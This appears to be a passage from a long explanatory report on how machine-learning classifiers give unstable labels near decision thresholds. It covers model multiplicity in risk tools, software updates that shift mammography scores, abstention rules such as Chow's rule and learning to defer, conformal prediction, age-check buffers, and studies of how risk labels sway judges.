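When random forests (models that combine many decision trees) were trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models gave them a different label from the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their label was practically a coin toss. On Old Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

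Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency on COMPAS. This is compatible with the 73% and 37% because the two teams measured different things. A group can contain more people whose label could change under some rival model without containing more people whose label often changes.

Later work suggests the COMPAS results are not typical of every risk tool. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They used over 10,000 past releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same label 91% of the time, so switching from one model to another would change about 9% of labels on average. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people,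 and the label for the other 30% or so could change depending on which model was chosen.

The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold, even though they gave very different weights to the same facts. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements kept the models' predictions similar. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's predicted risk, and error rates had to be similar across groups. The 91% figure may also be slightly too high, because the search covered only some of the possible rival models.

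Instability can vary widely between medical image classification tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image. The networks were in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their final layer. For one type of network classifying blood cells, the 50 networks gave conflicting labels on 1.2% of images. For another type classifying breast ultrasounds, they did so on 50%. The ultrasound networks were trained on 546 images, compared with nearly 12,000 for the blood cell networks.

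The small ultrasound dataset also made it hard to tell which version was best. For one type of network, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points among the 50 versions, but the team's statistical test could not show that any version was truly better than the rest. A hospital that picked the version with the highest accuracy would be relying partly on luck, and some patients' labels would depend on which version it picked.

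An unstable score matters less if the doctor or official who sees it would make the same decision anyway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research has rarely tested whether disagreements between models affect the final decision.

### Rewording a job interview answer

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested whether wording alone could change a language model's assessment of a job candidate. The study used 540 invented interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model had written each answer in three styles, and the three versions were meant to contain the same information.

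One version of the assessor scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An average of 3 or more meant "advance", 1.5 or less meant "do not advance", and anything between meant "defer". An answer scoring 3 on every criterion would advance, but changing one of those scores to 2 would change the label to "defer". A second version recorded what evidence each answer contained instead of scoring the answer.

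In the development stage, Alsayed compared 27 groups of three answers that an AI-assisted check had classed as equivalent. The scoring version gave differing recommendations within four of the groups, and the evidence version did so within two. In one group, about duplicate customer orders, the evidence version advanced one wording and rejected the other two. These rates are rough because there were so few groups, and four out of 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 34%.

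Alsayed then added a stability requirement. The system deferred all three equivalent wordings unless they all received the same definite recommendation. In a validation stage with 216 answers, this rule withheld 26 recommendations, 11 of which had disagreed with a reference judgment. It was useful at this stage because it withheld a group with a higher rate of disagreement than the full set, in which 26 of 192 recommendations had disagreed. In the final test, however, 10 of the 11 recommendations it withheld had agreed with the reference. All 10 came from groups in which the model advanced two wordings and deferred on the third.

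Requiring all three wordings to produce the same label is a strict rule, even when individual labels are fairly reliable. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of producing a stray label, all three will agree only 73% of the time. The reference judgments were also weak evidence of who deserved to advance, because most came from the same family of models that wrote the answers.

A real candidate gives one answer, so an employer would need software to reword it without changing its substance. In the final test, only 46 of the 72 groups passed the equivalence check. Clear communication may also be part of the job, in which case a change of wording is relevant.

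The stability rule ignores the model's stated confidence. A stated probability near the threshold is a reason to suspect an unstable label, but such probabilities were often poorly calibrated in the triage tests by Yamin and colleagues, and they don't show how likely the label is to change. Measuring that requires running the same case repeatedly.

### When an update moves the scores

Retraining pushes some people's scores up and others' down. An update to the equipment can push almost everyone's in the same direction.

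This happened in a study of breast screening in north-east Scotland, which ran one version of a commercial AI product on about 56,000 past screenings. Engineers had upgraded the software on four mammography machines at different times during the screening period. At a fixed threshold, the monthly share of women the AI would have recalled for more tests rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% afterwards. Human readers' recall rates showed no such jump. The rise followed the upgrade date on each machine, so a change in the women attending is very unlikely to explain it.

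The vendor then calculated a threshold of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for images taken after it. A mammogram with a score of 0.35 would therefore be positive under the old machine software and negative under the new software.

Using a different machine can also change a borderline case's label. University of St. Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging* describes a Swiss study in which a single threshold for three types of machine flagged 18.6% of mammograms. Using a separate threshold for each type flagged 12.7% and improved the screening results.

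Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, saw the problem in live use when they ran Google's system at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect patients' care. The initial thresholds, based on images from about 2016, produced recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services, which were above the target. After about two weeks the team set stricter thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the system still ranked the women well even though a given score no longer meant the same thing.

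An update to the AI can change individual patients' scores while leaving the totals almost unchanged. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial system on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. These included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening had found nothing or raised a false alarm. The old version gave 90 of these cancers the top risk score of 10 and the new version gave it to 89, but 23 had moved into the top score and 24 had moved out.

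The newer version was better overall. Among the cancers found by screening, 58 moved into the top score and 11 moved out. When interval cancers are included, 81 moved in and 35 moved out. A hospital that compared only the total number of cancers with the top score under each version would see a gain of 46, but would not know that 35 cancers had lost that score.

### Unstable labels and wrong labels

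The same Norwegian data show that a label can stay the same across versions and still be wrong. Of the 200 interval cancers, 87 scored below 10 under both versions, and 47 scored below 10 under only one. If a hospital had treated only a 10 as positive, most of the cancers missed by at least one version would have been missed by both. Some of them may not have been visible on the mammogram at all, in which case retraining would not help.

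Agreement between models is a good guide to accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose 80% of models call an image positive, and 80% of such images really are positive. A randomly chosen model is then wrong 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two randomly chosen models disagree equally often. Lockfisch and colleagues cite research showing that this equality holds approximately for well-calibrated groups of neural networks. But in their chest X-ray data, all 50 networks in a set gave the same wrong answer for some images, presumably because they had learned the same misleading pattern.

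The Catalan models seem to have shared most of their mistakes too. The basic version was wrong about 35% of the people in the test. If the 78 alternatives had the same error rate, any two of them would both be wrong about roughly 30% of people, while disagreeing about only 9%. Comparing the models with one another would therefore miss most of the errors.

Models can also share errors far from the threshold. If every model gives a person a score of 0.95 because of a record that belongs to somebody else with the same name, the label is stable. A review of only borderline cases would miss the mistake.

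### What steadies a label, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several models, which narrows the range of borderline scores but doesn't eliminate it. If the models' errors are independent, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.04 / √10, or about 0.013. The chance of a negative label for the applicant at 0.53 then falls from 23% to about 1%. But for somebody at 0.51 it falls only from 40% to 21%, and for somebody at exactly 0.50 it stays at 50%.

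Averaging models requires an agency to train, store and run ten models instead of one, and makes it harder to explain a person's score to them. It also doesn't correct an error that all the models share. Nor does it help when the photograph is bad, and the remedy for that is to take several photographs.

Requiring the models to be unanimous is stricter. Ten models would all agree about the applicant at 0.53 only 8% of the time, so the case would nearly always go to another process. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this rule generally made the remaining labels steadier and more accurate but reduced coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides itself. Cooper and colleagues set a looser requirement, a self-consistency of 0.75, and almost half of the people in the COMPAS data would not have met it.

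More accurate models can make labels more consistent without leaving any case undecided. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 85% to 89%, and the share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 13 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate or stable overall, although about 5% of images switched between stable and unstable.

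Another approach is to adjust the models until they agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that finds groups of cases on which two models differ substantially and moves the models' predictions for those cases closer together. This may reduce accuracy somewhat.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from the 78 models. Compared with their basic model, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised accuracy from 65% to 71%, but the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17% to 31%. For 1,000 people, 29% of whom reoffend, that means about 108 fewer false positives and 41 more misses. The change reduces total harm only if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive.

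Much of this effect resembles that of raising the threshold. The average of sensitivity and specificity barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%. The training data also contained too many reoffenders, because a person can't be confirmed to have stayed out of prison for five years until those years have passed. Scores from such data tend to be too high, so always taking the lowest score partly corrects them. This rule might work less well with a model whose scores were already calibrated.

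An agency can also keep one model unchanged. This guarantees the same label for the same file, but the label still depends on which model the agency happened to pick. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, proposes that developers measure how much the labels from similar models differ for each case and report this to the organisations using the system. Those organisations could then treat a label with more caution if it varies between models.

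Before an update, a hospital can run the old and new software on the same cases and count how many patients change label, as Larsen and colleagues did. It can then reset the threshold if necessary, though this takes a lot of data. The Scottish recalibration used over 16,000 past screenings. Monitoring the software afterwards is harder, because recall rates vary from week to week and cancers are rare. At the London sites, an excess of recalls was obvious within two weeks. But a threshold that had become too high could take years to detect, because many of the missed cancers would be found only between screenings or at the next one, three years later.

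## When should a classifier decline to decide?

Averaging several models or testing an update can make a borderline label more stable, but the classifier still has to give one. It could instead abstain, giving no label and sending the case to a human reviewer or a further test. Abstention takes time and money and can itself do harm, so it needs a rule for which cases justify it.

### Chow's rule

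Under the standard rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from referring the case. The rule comes from C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose every error carries a loss of 1 and every referral a loss of c. If the probability of the condition is p, a negative label is wrong with probability p and a positive label with probability 1 − p. Both labels have a higher expected loss than a referral when p is between c and 1 − c, so the classifier should abstain there. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier gives a positive label above 0.8 and a negative one below 0.2, and the scores in between form the review band. If c is 0.5, the band disappears, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

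### Unequal harms

This band is centred on 0.5 only because the two errors cost the same. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to unequal costs. Suppose the reviewer is always right and a review costs C_R. A negative label has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and a positive label has one of (1 − p) × C_FP. Review is cheaper than both when

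C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

In the ovarian tumour example, an unnecessary operation does 5 units of harm, and a missed cancer does 80 units that treatment would have avoided. Suppose a specialist's review does 1 unit of harm through delay and extra tests. The review band then runs from 1/80, or about 1%, to 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The single threshold for the same harms was about 6%.

| Risk of cancer | Send home | Operate | Review | Least harmful |
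|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1 | Send home |
| 3% | 2.4 | 4.85 | 1 | Review |
| 10% | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 40 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 72 | 0.5 | 1 | Operate |

The review band extends less than five percentage points below the single threshold but 74 points above it, because the two expected harms fall at different rates. The expected harm of sending a patient home falls by 0.8 units for each percentage point decrease in risk, so it soon drops below the 1 unit expected from a review. The expected harm of operating falls by only 0.05 units for each percentage point increase. A hospital that reviewed only patients near the threshold, say from 3% to 9%, would operate without review on a patient with a 10% risk, although a review would do less than a quarter of the expected harm.

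A band this wide would also keep the specialists busy. In the ovarian tumour data, about 26% of patients had a predicted risk between 6% and 50%, so even more would fall between 1% and 80%. A more harmful review justifies a narrower band:

| Harm of a review | Review band |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% to 90% |
| 1 | 1.25% to 80% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 60% |
| 4 | 5% to 20% |
| 4.7 or more | None |

The last row follows from Hu's condition that a band exists only if C_R is less than C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP). Here that limit is 400/85, or about 4.7. When C_R reaches it, the two ends of the band meet at the single threshold.

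Organisations that use round-number thresholds instead may skip reviews that would reduce expected harm. *Confidence Thresholding*, a guidance page from the Alan Turing Institute, gives an example in which predictions with over 95% confidence proceed automatically, those from 70% to 95% may get an extra check, and those below 70% get extensive oversight. A patient with a 4% risk of ovarian cancer would then go home without a review, because the classifier is 96% confident that she is healthy. Her expected harm would be 3.2 units, compared with 1 unit if her case were reviewed. The guidance warns that choosing such thresholds takes calibration and knowledge of the field.

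Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. As with a single threshold, a hospital can recalibrate the scores or use local cases to find the pair of thresholds that causes the least harm.

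### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers make errors, and a mistaken reviewer can overturn a correct label. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include this in the cost of review. If the reviewer is right with probability a,

expected cost of review = C_R + (1 − a) × (p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP)

The next table applies the formula to the ovarian tumour example, with a review that does 1 unit of harm.

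| Reviewer's accuracy | Review band |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% to 80% |
| 95% | 1.6% to 43% |
| 90% | 2.1% to 28% |
| 80% | 3.1% to 15% |
| 70% | 4.3% to 9% |
| 60% | None |

The top of the band falls fastest because patients there probably have cancer, and a reviewer who wrongly sends one home does 80 units of harm. At a 60% risk of cancer, the expected harm is 2 units for operating without a review and 3.5 units for a review by a doctor who is right 95% of the time. The formula assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. If reviewers do worse on cases that are hard for the classifier, the band should be narrower still.

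Yu and colleagues tested these ideas on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. They assumed penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The results cover 1,208 days and rely on a simulated reviewer who is always right.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50%, no review | 0% | 2.6 |
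| Threshold based on costs, no review | 0% | 0.60 |
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.42 |
| Separate model of the classifier's errors | 44% | 0.57 |

Moving the single threshold achieved most of the saving, before any review. The separate error model combined six kinds of information, such as disagreement between models. It ranked predictions by their likelihood of being wrong slightly better than plain confidence did, but using it still cost more than using Chow's rule. Because misses cost so much, the error model had to accurately estimate error risks of around 1%, and it had only 1,195 examples to learn from.

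The researchers also calculated how accurate a reviewer must be to raise overall accuracy. The classifier was already right on 93% of the days that the error model referred, so a reviewer had to beat 93% on those days. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. An agency can make the same comparison by testing both its classifier and its reviewers on the cases it would refer.

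### Trading coverage for accuracy

In selective classification, a classifier declines to decide when its confidence falls below a set minimum. Many engineers choose this minimum without estimating the harm from a wrong decision or from no decision. Raising the minimum lowers the classifier's coverage, the share of cases it decides, and usually raises its accuracy on those cases.

Suppose a classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, including 475 of the 500 about which it is most confident. If it decides only those 500, its accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. The 95% figure means little unless it is reported with the coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides, which here is 50%. The classifier was right on 375 of the other 500, so reviewers must get more than 75% of those harder cases right to improve on its decisions.

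A rise in average accuracy can also hide a fall for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, the classifier could rely on a misleading shortcut. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and so miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

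Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did much less well:

- On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
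- On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, it fell as coverage fell.

An invented example shows how abstaining can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 40 of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube. The missing tube lowers its confidence in the correct label, so it has low confidence in 25 of the 40 correct labels but only 20 of the 60 wrong ones. If it abstains on those 45 patients, it keeps 15 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, and its accuracy drops from 40% on the whole group to 27% on the patients it still labels. The patients it refers may benefit from review, but 40 of the 60 it misdiagnoses never reach a reviewer.

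Jones and colleagues found that a partial remedy is to train the classifier to be similarly accurate for every group before allowing it to abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy for each group. Developers must identify the groups in advance and know who belongs to each one during training. An agency that can't retrain its classifier can at least measure accuracy and coverage separately for each group at the abstention band it plans to use.

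### Comparing the classifier with the reviewer

Selective classification depends only on the classifier's confidence. Sending low-confidence cases to a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer also struggles with them, and the classifier may be confident but wrong in other cases that a person would easily get right. Learning to defer, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines as choosing between an automated prediction and a human expert, accounts for the weaknesses of both. It requires past cases for which the classifier's score, the expert's decision and the correct answer are all known.

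The best-known medical example is CoDoC, from researchers at Google and its partners. Because hospitals often can't alter a licensed product, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, left the diagnostic AI unchanged and trained a small second model to choose between the AI and the clinicians. For each possible AI score, the second model estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right about people with the disease and people without it. It weighs these estimates by how much the hospital values sensitivity relative to specificity, and sends the scan to the clinicians if they do better on the weighted comparison.

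The data used to fit this model included only 243 cancers among 12,169 screenings. With so few cancers, many different review bands would have fitted equally well by chance, much as several thresholds can share the highest Youden index. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores.

The researchers tested CoDoC on the past mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally two people read each mammogram, and a third sometimes settles disagreements. When CoDoC referred some scans to these readers and let the AI decide the rest, sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for the human readers alone. Specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1%, which means about 200 fewer women recalled unnecessarily. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, although these rates imply a reduction of about a fifth. Human workload fell by 66%.

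CoDoC was less consistent on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. It cut false positives by 5–15% without losing sensitivity when paired with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. A score can help divide cases between the AI and clinicians only if it helps predict which of them is more likely to be right.

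All these results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. The radiologists had read every mammogram, and they might read differently if an AI removed all the easy cases from their lists.

### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return more than one label. In a yes-or-no task, the possible results are "positive", "negative", both labels or neither. A single label becomes the decision, and any other result goes to a reviewer.

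Suppose the developers want the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. They take cases with known outcomes that the classifier did not see in training, and record the probability it assigned to each true label. They then find the cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new person, the set includes every label whose probability is at least that high. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which returns both labels more often, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

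The 90% is an average over everybody, so a particular person's set may not have a 90% chance of being right. The rate can also be lower among people with the condition. If 50 of 1,000 people have it, a system could reach 90% by including the true label for 900 of the healthy people and none of the 50.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested seven kinds of classifier on 15 public datasets, including records of loan defaults, card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures. At a coverage target of 90%, the standard conformal method's prediction sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of positive cases on average. For truck failures, which made up 1.7% of the records in their dataset, the figure fell below 1% with some classifiers.

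The remedy is to calculate separate limits for positive and negative cases on how improbable an included label can be. This raised the share of positive cases whose label set included the correct label to 92.2%, but the share of cases without exactly one label rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version designed to reduce costs reached 97.7% and left 72% of cases for people to decide. A method can meet its target by abstaining often, because a set containing both labels always includes the correct one.

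The 90% guarantee also covers all cases together, so more than 10% of the automatic decisions can be wrong. Suppose 40% of people get both labels, and the set leaves out the true label for 10% of people. All of those mistakes fall among the 60% who got a single label, so one in six automatic decisions is wrong, even though the system meets its 90% target.

Singh and colleagues report that their method also lowers costs, but the size of the saving is unclear. They give the average cost of a single cost-based threshold as 0.34 in one place and 0.51 in another. Their lowest cost, 0.02 per case with 72% of cases going to reviewers, is possible only if reviews are almost free.

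Another approach, from *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026), puts a range around the score itself, because the data may be compatible with many scoring rules that give a person different scores. If all the possible scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the person gets that label. If they fall on both sides, the person stays unclassified while somebody looks for more information. If the decision can't wait, the method chooses at random. Under certain conditions, these choices minimise the worst-case regret, which is the most by which the decision could turn out worse than the best one. The range depends on what the data can establish, while the width of Chow's band depends on the costs, so a person can be a borderline case under one method and not the other.

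### When reviewers are scarce

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, but a reviewer who takes one case can't take another. Yu and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to refer the cases where review would reduce expected harm the most. In the ovarian tumour example with a perfect reviewer, that reduction is largest at the single threshold of about 6%, where it is 3.7 units. A hospital with few specialists should therefore narrow its referral band towards that threshold. If it reviewed only patients for whom the reduction was at least 2 units, the band would run from about 4% to 40%.

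*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) simulated 10,000 cases, most with scores near 0 or 1, and searched for the best pair of thresholds for each review budget. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. When reviewers handled 20% of cases, F1 reached about 0.93, compared with the roughly 0.88 that the paper's assumptions imply for no review. Each further batch of reviews added less than the one before.

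The researchers then applied the method to their company's software for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to reviewers. But they had no true labels for these pairs, so they assumed that the software's probabilities were right and that the reviewers never made mistakes.

A review band can also create more work than the staff can do. If an agency receives 10,000 cases a month and refers 38% of them, it needs 3,800 reviews. With staff for 3,000, the backlog grows by 800 cases every month. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* varies the penalty for referral with the queue, so the classifier should decide more cases itself when reviewers are busy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also models how a reviewer's accuracy changes with the work already done.

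These adjustments make the label depend on when a case arrives. If a long queue raised the harm of a review from 1 unit to 4, the band for the tumour patients would shrink to 5–20%. A patient with a 30% risk would see a specialist in a quiet week and go straight to surgery in a busy one. This may do the least harm overall, but a hospital would struggle to explain it to the patient.

### Breast screening and age checks

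In breast screening, AI can decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, rather than replacing them. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual-reading group.

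The extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out the increase that the researchers defined in advance as unacceptable. The trial is much stronger evidence than a test on old records because the system affected real decisions. It supports the procedure as a whole, but doesn't show that 10 is a better threshold than 9. A borderline score also matters less here than in most systems, because a radiologist still reads the mammogram of a woman who scores 9.

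Age checks use a review band. The legal age for buying alcohol in Britain is 18, but many shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Software that estimates age from a face can likewise pass people who look 25 or older and ask everyone else for a document, so it never has to refuse anyone based on a guess.

Larger errors require a wider buffer. In a 2024 test by the US standards institute NIST, the best software was off by about three years on average when estimating people's ages from visa photographs. The next table assumes errors of roughly that size, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years.

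| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds asked for proof | 30-year-olds asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 16% | 40% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 77% | 11% |
| 28 | 0.3% | 93% | 31% |

On these assumptions, a three-year buffer still lets through about one 17-year-old in six. A seven-year buffer stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but most 22-year-olds would have to prove their age. If the software's errors were half as large, a threshold of 21 would stop as many 17-year-olds as 25 does now, and only about 31% of 22-year-olds would need a document. However, averages can hide differences between groups. If the software tends to overestimate the ages of some girls, for example, they need a wider buffer than the overall figures suggest.

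### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

A review band catches cases with middling scores. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these ambiguous cases from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A broken sensor, a rare disease or a deliberate attempt to fool the software can all produce a novel case. The classifier may give such a case a score of 99%, which a review band would miss even if it were widened from 20–80% to 10–90%.

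The usual safeguard is a separate filter that refers any case too far from the training data, whatever score the classifier gives it. Yu and colleagues tried this when they moved their Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34–83% of days. Chow's rule referred only 8–36% of days, because the classifier was confident in many of its mistakes. The filter sent every day at every station to the reviewer.

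Sending every case to a reviewer was probably the right response to such a bad classifier, and with a perfect reviewer it was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. But the filter could not identify which unfamiliar cases the classifier would still get right. It can also miss a change in what the inputs mean. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with a certain blood test result, their data will look the same as before, and the old classifier will overestimate their risk with full confidence.

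### Two lines instead of one

A review band replaces one threshold with two, and each has borderline cases. If the band runs from 1.25% to 80%, a small change in a scan can still determine whether a patient with a risk of about 1.25% sees a specialist.

Crossing a threshold usually has smaller consequences when there is a band, though. With a single threshold of 6%, everyone just below it goes home and everyone just above it has an operation. With the band and a perfect reviewer, nearly 99% of patients just above the lower threshold also go home, after a check, and the others have cancer. Around the upper threshold, 80% of patients have the operation on either side. The remaining 20% are healthy, and they avoid surgery only if their scores fall just inside the band. The band therefore protects borderline patients less well at the upper threshold than at the lower one, and an unreliable reviewer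 weakens the protection at both.

Referral can also burden the person referred. A woman called back after screening may spend weeks fearing cancer, and a 22-year-old without a passport or driving licence may be unable to prove their age. An organisation that counts only its reviewers' wages in C_R will refer too many people. In the tumour example, if including the patient's burden raises the harm of a review from 1 unit to 2, the top of the band falls from 80% to 60%.

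The effect of declining to decide depends largely on what happens while the person waits for a review. If a welfare office keeps paying a claimant during the review, the claimant may hardly notice it. If the office suspends the payments, everyone in the borderline band has in effect received a positive label, and the review only decides who gets their money back.

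## Do human reviewers correct errors near the threshold?

Sending a borderline case to a person helps only if that person decides it better than the classifier. The calculations in the previous section used a fixed accuracy for reviewers, as if they worked alone. In practice, reviewers often see the score or label first, and it may sway them. Useful measurements therefore include how much a label changes reviewers' decisions and whether their overrides (decisions that depart from the classifier's label or recommendation) are right more often than the label.

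### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Economists use a method called regression discontinuity to measure the effect of a label. People who score just below a threshold are, on average, very similar to people who score just above it, but only the second group gets the label. If judges jail 30% of the first group and 38% of the second, the label probably accounts for the eight-point difference. Jail may also become gradually more common as scores rise, so researchers fit a separate line to the data on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

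If reviewers judged every case purely on its facts, their decisions would not jump at the threshold, because the facts are nearly the same on either side of it. A jump shows that the label influenced reviewers, but not which group they treated correctly. The method fails if somebody can move a score across the threshold, perhaps by recording an answer differently for a defendant they want to help, or if something besides the label changes at the same score. Its results also apply only to people near the threshold.

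When a person makes the final decision, crossing the threshold changes the probability of jail but doesn't determine the outcome. *Regression Discontinuity*, a chapter of an online guide to data analysis, calls this the "fuzzy" version of the method. Researchers can still use it to estimate the effects of jail. Suppose the label raises the jail rate by eight percentage points and the rate of job loss by two, and affects jobs only through jail. Then about a quarter (2/8) of the people whom judges jailed because of the label lost a job as a result.

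### Labels that move judges

In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) explains that COMPAS, the risk tool described in the first section, labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. A judge can therefore see one defendant labelled "low" and another "medium" when their raw scores are almost the same.

The economist Bo Cowgill used these boundaries in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) to study pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida. Defendants just above a boundary spent roughly one to four weeks longer in jail before trial than those just below it. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained records on more than 11,000 pretrial defendants screened in 2013 and 2014.

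Cowgill's result covers one county, and it concerns how long people stayed in jail, not whether they should have been there. ProPublica's data is hard to use for the second question because its two-year file overstates reoffending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file left out people followed for less than two years unless they had already reoffended, so it contains about 40% too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake need not affect the jump in jail time, but anyone who used the file to judge who deserved the longer stay would overestimate the risk of reoffending.

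*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, supports this conclusion with a broader comparison in the same county. It uses over 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges became much less likely to confine people whom COMPAS rated low-risk, and much more likely to confine those it rated high-risk, than they had been with similar people before. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Because the researchers compared whole risk bands, they can't say how much of the change happened at the boundaries.

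Kentucky allows a cleaner test, because judges there already saw whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk. Comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high would mix the effect of the new recommendation with the effect of the word "high". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, therefore subtracted the difference at that boundary before June 2011. For example, using invented figures, if lenient bail dropped by 5 points at the boundary before the change and by 17 points afterwards, the policy would account for 12 points.

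In the real data, lenient decisions rose by about 40% for defendants near the boundary. Part of the rise came from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the new policy called for their use. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases and attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation alone.

The recommendation changed decisions even when it gave judges no new information. Among defendants with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low-risk, lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common. Albright attributes this to judges being less exposed to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever designed it. A judge who releases someone just above the threshold cannot, even though the facts of the case are practically the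 same.

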